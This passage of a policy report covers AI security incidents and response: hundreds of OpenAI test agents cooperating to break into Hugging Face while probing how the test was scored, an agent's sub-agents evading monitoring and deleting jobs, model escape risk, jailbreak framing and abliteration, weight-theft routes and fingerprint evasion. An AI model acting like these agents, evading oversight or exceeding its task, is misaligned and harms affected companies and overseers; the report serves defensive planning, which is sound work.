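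OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight to make them better at spotting this type of behaviour, so the result is probably too favourable. They may do less well on an incident that looks different.

### Why the victim used a Chinese model

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, most of which had failed and some of which were decoys. Its staff first tried to reconstruct what had happened using leading commercial AI models, which meant submitting large quantities of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

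The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would usually have expected. The logs and the credentials in them never left Hugging Face's systems, so using a Chinese model did not expose the data to China. Keeping the data in-house during an investigation is an advantage over using any hosted model, even one that would do the analysis.

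Hugging Face did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. A criminal can easily pose as a victim, so a provider that helped everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would help attackers too. The provider had no way to check who was asking. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes that a victim send verifiable evidence of its identity, the origin of the logs and the purpose of the request, so that the provider could make a narrow exception. OpenMined promotes its own technology for this, but its diagnosis of the problem seems right. OpenAI already had a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack.

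A coordination centre could vouch for response teams in advance, as FIRST does informally for its members. Providers would then know that a request from the Portuguese hospital's response team was probably genuine. This would save time, but the team would still depend on a provider's approval during an emergency. SANS, a security training organisation, advises teams to test an open-weight model beforehand rather than rely on getting an exception.

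Few hospitals could run such a model themselves. A centre might run one for them, but they would have to give it logs that contain passwords. There is also a political risk. OpenMined notes that the Trump administration is reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If it adopts them, American responders will need another model that is good enough and has no provider who can refuse the work.

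### Outside investigators and the law

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's own report gave no such number, but the company said the count was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

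With 700 agents sharing what they learn, stopping one does little to contain the incident, so responders need a way to stop a whole class of work at once. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests by type across the company.

The review also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. A centre that sends out early explanations should expect to correct some of them.

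The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

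The larger limitation is that they were asked to look mostly at 7 to 13 July, and not at OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs. The account of who ignored which alert therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is unflattering enough to be believable, but a coordination centre would find an independent review of the response more useful than another study of the agents.

Platformer points out that OpenAI was not obliged to publish this much detail. Arnold and Llerena say the main obstacle to applying the state reporting laws was showing that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also think relying on goodwill has a perverse effect, because a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, but Forlini could not establish when the FBI learned of it or how it responded.

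### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month earlier, Anthropic had taken the strongest measure after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the most direct public source for the order, a letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The letter cited national security and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Other Anthropic models were not affected.

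CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* shows that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Americans could legally have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from other users. The statement mentions no end date or conditions for lifting the order. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

The order itself worked, since a company with hundreds of millions of users began to withdraw a model within hours of being told to, but the procedure was poor. According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not specify its concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had to work out which report had prompted the order. It then found that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this exposed only a few minor, known weaknesses.

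Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the evidence look weak, and the government may have had secret information that it could not put in a letter. Even so, the two sides had no agreed way to test the claim or to try a milder measure first. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked the technique or suspended the accounts that used it while its engineers investigated. Anthropic supports giving the government power to stop unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

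The order also poorly matched the danger it was meant to address. It cut off foreign defenders whether or not they posed any risk, though an American could have used the same technique. The British AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, and the order's wording would apparently have covered the institute's foreign staff. A coordination centre would have had to tell hospitals and security teams abroad that they were about to lose a tool they relied on. Nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that other governments had any warning.

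Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would let a developer obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The next order would then be less disruptive in the United States, and perhaps easier to issue, but people in other countries would lose just as much access.

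Fable returned with its new classifier only a few weeks before it refused to help Hugging Face. Whether the classifier contributed to those refusals isn't known. But any filter that a developer adds after one incident may hinder responders in the next, so it would make sense to test each new filter on defenders' requests before restoring the model.

### Agreeing in advance what to do

Mengesha proposed in 2026 that the parties exchange "if-then" response plans before an emergency. Each writes down what it will do if a certain event happens and shows this to the others. For the Fable case, the plans might have read:

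- If the government learns of a way around a model's safeguards, it sends the developer the evidence, or an unclassified version, and says how serious it thinks the danger is.
- If the developer can reproduce the problem, it blocks the technique within 24 hours and warns other developers.
- If it can't block the technique in time, it withdraws the model from an agreed group of users, and the two sides set a test that the repaired model has to pass.

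Writing such plans privately is useful, but exchanging them lets the parties find conflicts early, when they are much easier to resolve than during an attack. A developer may assume it will have two days to examine the evidence, while the government assumes the model will be offline the same evening. The Portuguese hospital may be counting on a model that both plan to withdraw.

The plans wouldn't bind anyone, and a government under pressure could ignore its own. Published plans could also show attackers how much they can do before a developer reacts, so the parties might publish who will call whom and keep the exact thresholds private. No one can write a plan for every event. Few people would have thought to prepare for hundreds of agents cooperating through a software service, but that case would have been covered by a simpler rule to stop any test in which agents get around their restrictions.

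In 2025, authors at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, proposed a national regime with legal force. It has three phases:

1. Before deploying a leading model, the developer prepares a "national security case", an argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The regime also defines what counts as an incident.
2. When an incident happens, the developer notifies a government agency.
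3. The agency takes part in changing the developer's safety and security procedures, so that the same thing is less likely to happen again.

This follows American practice in fields such as civil nuclear power and aviation, where a company doesn't investigate a serious failure and decide on the remedy alone. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose its own repairs and the outside researchers did not assess them, a gap the third phase would have filled. In the Fable case, a written security case would have given officials and engineers a common starting point, because the developer would already have said which weaknesses it expected and why it considered them tolerable.

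But the regime covers models that a developer has deployed, and the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. To cover that model, the first phase would need to begin before internal testing. The regime is also national, so a foreign government would learn of an incident only if the agency chose to tell it. The second phase would therefore need a rule for passing warnings abroad.

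Joint exercises can show whether such arrangements work. In June 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to talk through a simulated AI security incident, and it held a second exercise that September. It used the lessons in a playbook, published in January 2025, that explains what information companies can voluntarily report and how the agency will handle it. The exercises were a useful start, but they focused on sharing information and did not test whether several governments could agree to withdraw a model.

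The events of July would make a good next exercise. The organisers could give Hugging Face's evidence to one team and OpenAI's to another team in a different country, then measure how long the teams take to discover they are investigating the same incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed four days from the first public disclosure. The organisers could then repeat the exercise with a coordination centre between the teams and see how much time it saves.

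## How weights get out and how well they are protected

In the emergencies of June and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could still switch their models off because, as far as anyone knows, nobody else had the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed 38 ways an attacker could try to steal the weights, from tricking an employee out of a password to an armed break-in. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another, so a developer with excellent software security can still lose a model to a bribed engineer.

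### The ways out

Outside attackers usually break into an ordinary machine or account first, then work towards a system that can read the weights. Developers can stop them at any step by updating software quickly, requiring a hardware key at login and keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems. But if a researcher has left a copy on an ordinary server, attackers can steal it without breaking into those systems.

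RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while one of the most capable states has more than an 80% chance. These estimates are for a single attempt against an average technology company, and exploiting such a flaw is only one step towards stealing the weights. But a state can try repeatedly. If each attempt at a complete theft had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

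Employees may already have the access that outsiders would first have to gain. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to a few tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A developer can avoid part of this dispute by letting researchers use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. It can also require two people to approve direct access, which stops someone acting alone, though two people working together could still steal the weights.

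Developers also rely on cloud companies, equipment makers and outside software. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. In 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that many critical data-centre components came mostly or only from China. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote its report, feared that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary security level (TIME's *Exclusive Report*).

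Someone inside a data centre could walk out with a drive or attach a device to a server. Guards and searches make this harder, and encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key. But chips normally need the weights in readable form while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during that time. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

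Partners with legitimate copies may have weaker security than the developer. Models from Meta and Mistral have leaked after the companies gave copies to selected users. A developer can avoid this by hosting the model and giving partners access over the internet instead of copies.

Unauthorized people can also get that access, but the developer can revoke it. In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

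RAND's list doesn't include a model escaping by itself. That possibility has seemed less far-fetched since July, when OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a research cluster. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) treats the company's own models hacking out of its systems as a risk alongside theft. Many of the defences against theft also apply to escape, but an escaping model starts out on machines that hold its weights.

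### Five levels of security

RAND also defined five security levels, which assessors still use. Each level describes the most capable attacker a system can probably keep out, and includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, records of who opened what |
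| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software that hinders copying, approval by several people, screening for insider threats |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
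| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving users |

Levels 3, 4 and 5 call for two, four and eight independent layers of security. If an intruder has a 20% chance of getting past any one layer, the chance of getting past all of them is 4% with two layers, 0.16% with four and about 0.0003% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an intruder who takes over that account faces a single layer.

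RAND presents the measures as guidance, not a formal standard. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder one of the most capable states if it had made the theft a priority. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer can isolate a model in storage but also has to connect it to millions of customers.

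### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The coverage does not identify the assessors or the missing protections, and it gives no ratings for other developers.

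Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that no leading developer, itself included, could withstand such attackers. ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's level 3, but RAND's level also covers insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting RAND's standard.

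The risk report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people for access to weights. But ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic removed the caveats on six of these controls from the public version without identifying which six. So outsiders can't tell how complete the protection is.

OpenAI told the press that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools (ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026)). Its reported answer did not include a security level.

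Since April, Anthropic has temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In November it postponed training its next model until January to strengthen its safeguards. By then it had also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That count doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many remain.

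Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting staff access, all of which could slow development. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is significant. A company that aimed for level 4 on its own would fall behind its rivals, while a rule for everyone would slow the rivals too. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its study, thinks the government should require developers to do much more.

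### Slowing the data down

Weights are so large that a developer can protect them by limiting outgoing data. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in about 4.4 hours. If only one gigabyte may leave each day, the same copy takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A thief could shorten this time by compressing the weights to four bits each, with some loss of quality.

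| Data that may leave | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a four-bit version (0.5 terabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a day | 40 days | 10 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 500 days |

In the hypothetical theft, the developer noticed the copying after 20 days. Copying a terabyte in that time takes 50 gigabytes a day, or about 4.6 megabits per second. That is roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream, which an alarm for unusually fast transfers could easily miss. A cap of one gigabyte a day would have limited the intruders to 20 gigabytes by day 20, or 2% of the terabyte, which is far too little to run the model.

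A model in public use has to send out answers, so its developer can't block all outgoing data. Suppose a server produces 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each. That is about 1.7 gigabytes a day, so a cap of 2 gigabytes per server would leave customers largely unaffected. But a thousand such servers would send out 1.7 terabytes a day. If intruders could hide pieces of the weights in 1% of that traffic, they would have the full 2 terabytes in just under four months. The developer would therefore have to limit each server and monitor the combined traffic from all of them.

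RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view seems reasonable for some systems. A limit is easy to work under on a cluster that stores an unreleased model, but much harder on a service with millions of users. Developers also have to move whole models between data centres, and each transfer needs an exception that a thief might exploit.

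At level 4, RAND wants the limit built into hardware, because an intruder with administrator access could switch off a software limit. Even a perfect limit would not stop:

- someone who carries out a drive
- theft from a partner or cloud host with its own copy
- theft of the model's design or training methods, which take up far less space than the weights and can leave in an engineer's head
- misuse of the model on the developer's own servers, as in the case of the contractors

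### What the public record shows

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. The Israeli news site ynet notes in *חשש בארה"ב* that the Financial Times story contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken either company's models. Gladstone heard of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property. TIME does not name the company or specify what they took, so it may not have been weights.

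On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five AI companies on the subject. The companies don't have to answer a letter from one member of Congress, and the reporting laws in force mostly don't cover a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. A developer that does notice may keep quiet, because publicity could embarrass it and show the thieves what it knows. A state that wants to use a stolen model quietly has no reason to reveal the theft. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the most capable intruders typically stay hidden for years.

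Suppose someone put the chance of at least one theft so far at 30% before checking the public record. If a theft had only a 20% chance of becoming public, finding no public case should lower that estimate to about 26%. If a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 4%. The 20% figure is probably closer to the truth for theft by a capable state. Criminals who tried to sell the weights would be easier to notice.

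Missing records can hide mistakes inside a company too. An Anthropic employee once gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and some of the agents it started ran outside the company's automated monitoring. Staff noticed only because one of these agents deleted many other jobs, ai.rud.is reports. No weights left the company, but an agent that only copied files might have gone unnoticed.

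### What distillation takes

There is far more public evidence of distillation, because the copier has to send questions to the developer's servers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

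By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
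| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The total is about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the two figures cover different periods. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to collect such conversations. Closing suspicious accounts does little against a company that buys transcripts from legitimate users.

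Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, and its customers saw Claude's answers under the Kimi name. Some of the requests contained surveillance footage and working passwords from major Chinese companies, which would explain Bessent's remark that Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

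The US agencies' advisory of 8 September named six Chinese firms. China denies the accusations. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that its embassy in Washington had called earlier White House accusations "pure slander". In September, Beijing threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It has published enough detail about accounts, dates and methods to make the campaigns credible, but outsiders can't check the totals. Computer Weekly points out that American developers face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

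The distillation campaigns mostly targeted reasoning, coding and long tasks, and Anthropic found in its own experiments that these skills spread to other subjects. A model trained on Claude's answers could become better at dangerous biology or hacking even if few of the answers dealt with either. Distillation does not transfer Claude's safeguards, so the new developer has to build its own.

However, the copier still needs its own model to train, along with chips, engineers and time, and the result may be weaker. Uren notes that DeepSeek put its own V4 model about three to six months behind the leading ones. Stolen weights need no further training, and they include abilities that no set of questions would have revealed. A thief can also take a model that the public can't use. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only selected partners can reach, but that restriction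 would not stop someone who broke into the servers that hold the model.

The scale of the campaigns is some evidence that the companies involved did not have Claude's weights, since with the weights they would have had little need for thousands of fake accounts. It is weaker evidence that intelligence services did not have them, since a service might keep a stolen model to itself.

Limits on outgoing data do not protect against distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation campaign as successful if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and training on them clearly improves a model at high-risk tasks. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts would total 200 megabytes, well within a limit of one gigabyte a day. To counter distillation, Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, checks some users' identities and gives users only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which are less useful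 for training. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that by making a model harder to copy through its answers, these measures make stealing the weights more attractive.

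## What can still be done once weights are abroad

The developer in the hypothetical theft now knows that a copy of its model is running on another continent. Its staff can cancel the credentials the intruders used and repair the flaw that let them in, which helps protect the next model but does nothing about the copy. Because the developer still has the original, it can find out what the stolen copy can do and use the same model to help people prepare.

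### What happens to each lever

| Lever on a hosted model | Once a copy runs elsewhere | Nearest substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading usage logs | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to keep logs | Records from the hosting company, usually with a court order |
| Suspending accounts | The thief decides who has access | Persuading the host to cut off the servers |
| Restricting functions | The screening systems stayed behind, and the holder can remove the model's refusals | None |
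| Withdrawing the model | The copy keeps running | Seizing the machines before anyone makes another copy |
| Repairing flaws in the model | The thief doesn't have to install anything | Fixing the software that the model might attack |

The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that developers permanently lose such options when they publish a model's weights. Theft differs in that there may at first be only one stolen copy. If the foreign host isolates the right server on the first night, that could contain the leak. A week later, the thief may have a backup on an offline drive, and nobody can prove that no such backup exists.

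The best recent evidence on safeguards comes from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model. It refused a plainly malicious hacking request, but complied 64% of the time when researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise. Anthropic also tried "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed roughly the same. Other developers posted altered versions within days of the launch.

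Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests. AISI found something similar with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task and then did it after a few more attempts. A thief would have to work out the alterations for a closed model without published instructions, which would probably take a skilled team days or weeks.

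The thief doesn't get the developer's later updates. As the developer trains better models, defenders with access to them should gradually gain an advantage over the thief.

### How two earlier leaks spread

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later, on 3 March, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent, which let people download the files from each other instead of from a central server. On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies that users had posted there, and it did. Two weeks after that, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a script for downloading the weights, and GitHub removed the script the next day. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had already written software that ran a small version of LLaMA on a laptop.

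Both sites quickly did what Meta asked, but the torrent continued because no single company was hosting it. Some people who already had the files were also improving them.

On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a compressed model with 70 billion weights, called Miqu, on Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the poster might credit Mistral. The leak therefore doesn't show whether removal works, since nobody tried it.

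These leaks are a poor guide to the theft of a leading closed model. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, the models were weak by today's standards, and the people who leaked them wanted others to have them. Spies or criminals who steal a valuable model have good reasons to keep it to themselves. Today's largest models are also much harder to run than LLaMA was. Still, the LLaMA leak shows how little time there is to respond once somebody decides to publish.

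### Recognising the copy

Before asking a foreign company to shut down servers, a centre needs some confidence that those servers hold the stolen model. Investigators can check this fairly easily if they can get hold of the model file. Training normally starts from random numbers, so models trained separately by different companies have unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. A copy's weights stay close to the original's, even after some further training. A thief can disguise the copy by rearranging parts of the network without changing its answers, but investigators can often reverse this.

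More often, investigators can only send questions to the suspect model over the internet. The developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, which means training the model to give odd answers to a few secret questions. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each. Its chance of getting three or more right is then about one in a million. Even if the thief's further training wipes out most of the planted answers, the few that survive would be strong evidence. They could also help distinguish a stolen model from a distilled one, because a company that copied the model by questioning it is unlikely to have asked the secret questions.

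Models can also carry accidental fingerprints. In 2024 a team of Stanford students released a model that could read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips, an ability that a Tsinghua University lab had given its own model using unpublished scans. The students' model made the same mistakes as the lab's, and the students apologised for copying it. But they had made little effort to hide the resemblance.

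Fingerprints are less reliable against someone who knows about them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes attacks that defeated ten recently proposed schemes while leaving the models useful. Whoever hosts the model can, for example, filter out answers that look like planted ones. A match is therefore much better evidence than the lack of one, and a centre that finds no fingerprint shouldn't tell its members that the model isn't the leaked one.

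Watermarks in a model's text are less useful still. The usual method slightly changes which words the software picks, so that a detector can find the pattern later, but a thief can run the model with different software that leaves out this step. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists watermarking, along with monitoring and access controls, among the protections that fail once weights are out. Without a working watermark, it is hard to trace an attack to a particular model. A different hidden mark in each authorised copy of the weights can show which recipient leaked it, though only after the leak. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model was watermarked, but not whether this was how the company identified the customer.

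### What the thief does with it

What a centre can do depends on whether the thief hides the model, makes money from it or publishes it.

| | A state keeps it secret | Criminals use or sell it | Someone posts it publicly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal by hosts | Unlikely to work if the state owns the servers | Works against rented servers, at least for a while | Slows casual users |
| Watching computing power | Reveals only very large-scale use | May reveal a large service | Of little use with many small users |
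| Fingerprints | Outsiders can't test the model | Investigators can buy access and test it | Confirm what has leaked |
| Legal action and sanctions | Mainly a deterrent to others | Arrests and seizures, often slow | Keep established companies from using it |
| Early warning | The main remedy | Very useful | Urgent |

A state intelligence service that kept its copy secret would probably run the model in its own data centre, where there is no independent host to call. One copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the largest chips, and even a few dozen would be hard to spot in a data centre that has tens of thousands. If the service ran a thousand copies at once to search for software flaws, it would need at least 8,000 chips. Other governments might notice a cluster of that size, but they still wouldn't know which model was running on it.

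A government can impose sanctions if it is confident about who stole the weights. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese AI companies, as Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. The Entity List restricts what American companies may export to the organisations on it. Bessent was responding to distillation, not to stolen weights. The threat is serious for a company that needs American chips and foreign customers, but an intelligence service has neither to lose. Punishing it might discourage the next theft but wouldn't get the model back.

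The remaining option is to help the likely targets. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for a restricted model, through theft or its own research. Restricting the original no longer denies that state the capability, but it does keep a useful tool from defenders. After a secret theft, the developer therefore has a reason to let more hospitals, power companies and software makers use the hosted model. Publishing the weights would still be a mistake. Amateurs and small criminal groups usually have no substitute, so in Commey's model they gain nearly the full benefit of a public release.

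A criminal group that sells the weights creates a competitor, because the buyer can resell them. It would probably earn more by keeping the weights on its own servers and charging for access. But a hosted service has customers, payments and an internet address, which give investigators leads. They could pose as customers, ask the secret questions and trace the servers.

Authorities have worked across borders to shut down criminal services before. Uren reports that in July 2026, German and American authorities disrupted 200 servers belonging to Kratos, which supplied criminals with phishing tools, and Indonesian authorities arrested its developer. A centre could help with a similar operation by asking several hosting companies to act in the same hour, so that the operators can't move their service from one company to the next. The operators might restart from a backup, but they would have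 to find new servers and win back their customers.

Prosecutions are slower. Two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider were sentenced in July 2026 for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. A two-year case may deter other criminals, but by then the stolen model will be long out of date.

If someone posts the weights publicly, speed matters most. At about 1.5 terabytes, Kimi K3 takes some 33 hours to download over a connection of 100 megabits per second, whereas LLaMA's roughly 220 gigabytes would have taken about five. If hosts remove a file as large as Kimi K3 within a few hours, many people won't have finished downloading it. A centre could send hosts a digital signature of each file so that they can block exact copies automatically. Compressing or slightly altering the weights changes the signature, so this works best on the first day.

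Hosting companies can still limit the use of a model after its weights have leaked. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes Kimi K3 as open but not runnable by most people who hold it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most users of a leaked model of that size would have to rent machines or pay someone else to run it. If the large cloud companies refuse to offer it, many casual users will never use it, though determined ones will find another host.

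The law has a similar effect, because established companies won't want to build products on stolen weights. It has less influence on anyone the courts can't reach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models even though the licence forbade it.

Once the weights are public, the centre no longer has to worry that a wide warning will reveal the theft, so it can tell everyone what the model can do and which systems need attention first.

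### How much time there is

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage only until others can download a comparable one. If comparable open weights appear *g* months after the leak, and the developer detects the leak after *d* months, the centre has *g* − *d* months in which its work makes a difference. With *g* = 6 and *d* = 2, it has four months.

The newest overall estimate of *g* is shorter than that, at 93 days. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level on a combined index of benchmarks that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Three earlier flagship models took between 71 and 130 days to catch up, while Amazon's Ergo, whose weights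 came out on 1 December, took 175.

Estimates of the lag are mostly longer for hacking. In September, CAISI, the American testing centre, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, tested the same model on different benchmarks and found a longer lag. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

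| Estimate of the lag | *g* in months | Time left if detection takes 20 days | Two months | Four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 6 | 5.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Raschka, overall ability | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | None |
| CAISI, hacking | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | None |
| Barry, hacking | 6–7 | 5.3–6.3 | 4–5 | 2–3 |

In the hypothetical theft, the developer noticed after 20 days, which leaves the centre useful time on any of these estimates. If the developer had taken four months to notice, the centre might have had none. Faster detection adds as much time as slower competitors do, and the developer can improve detection.

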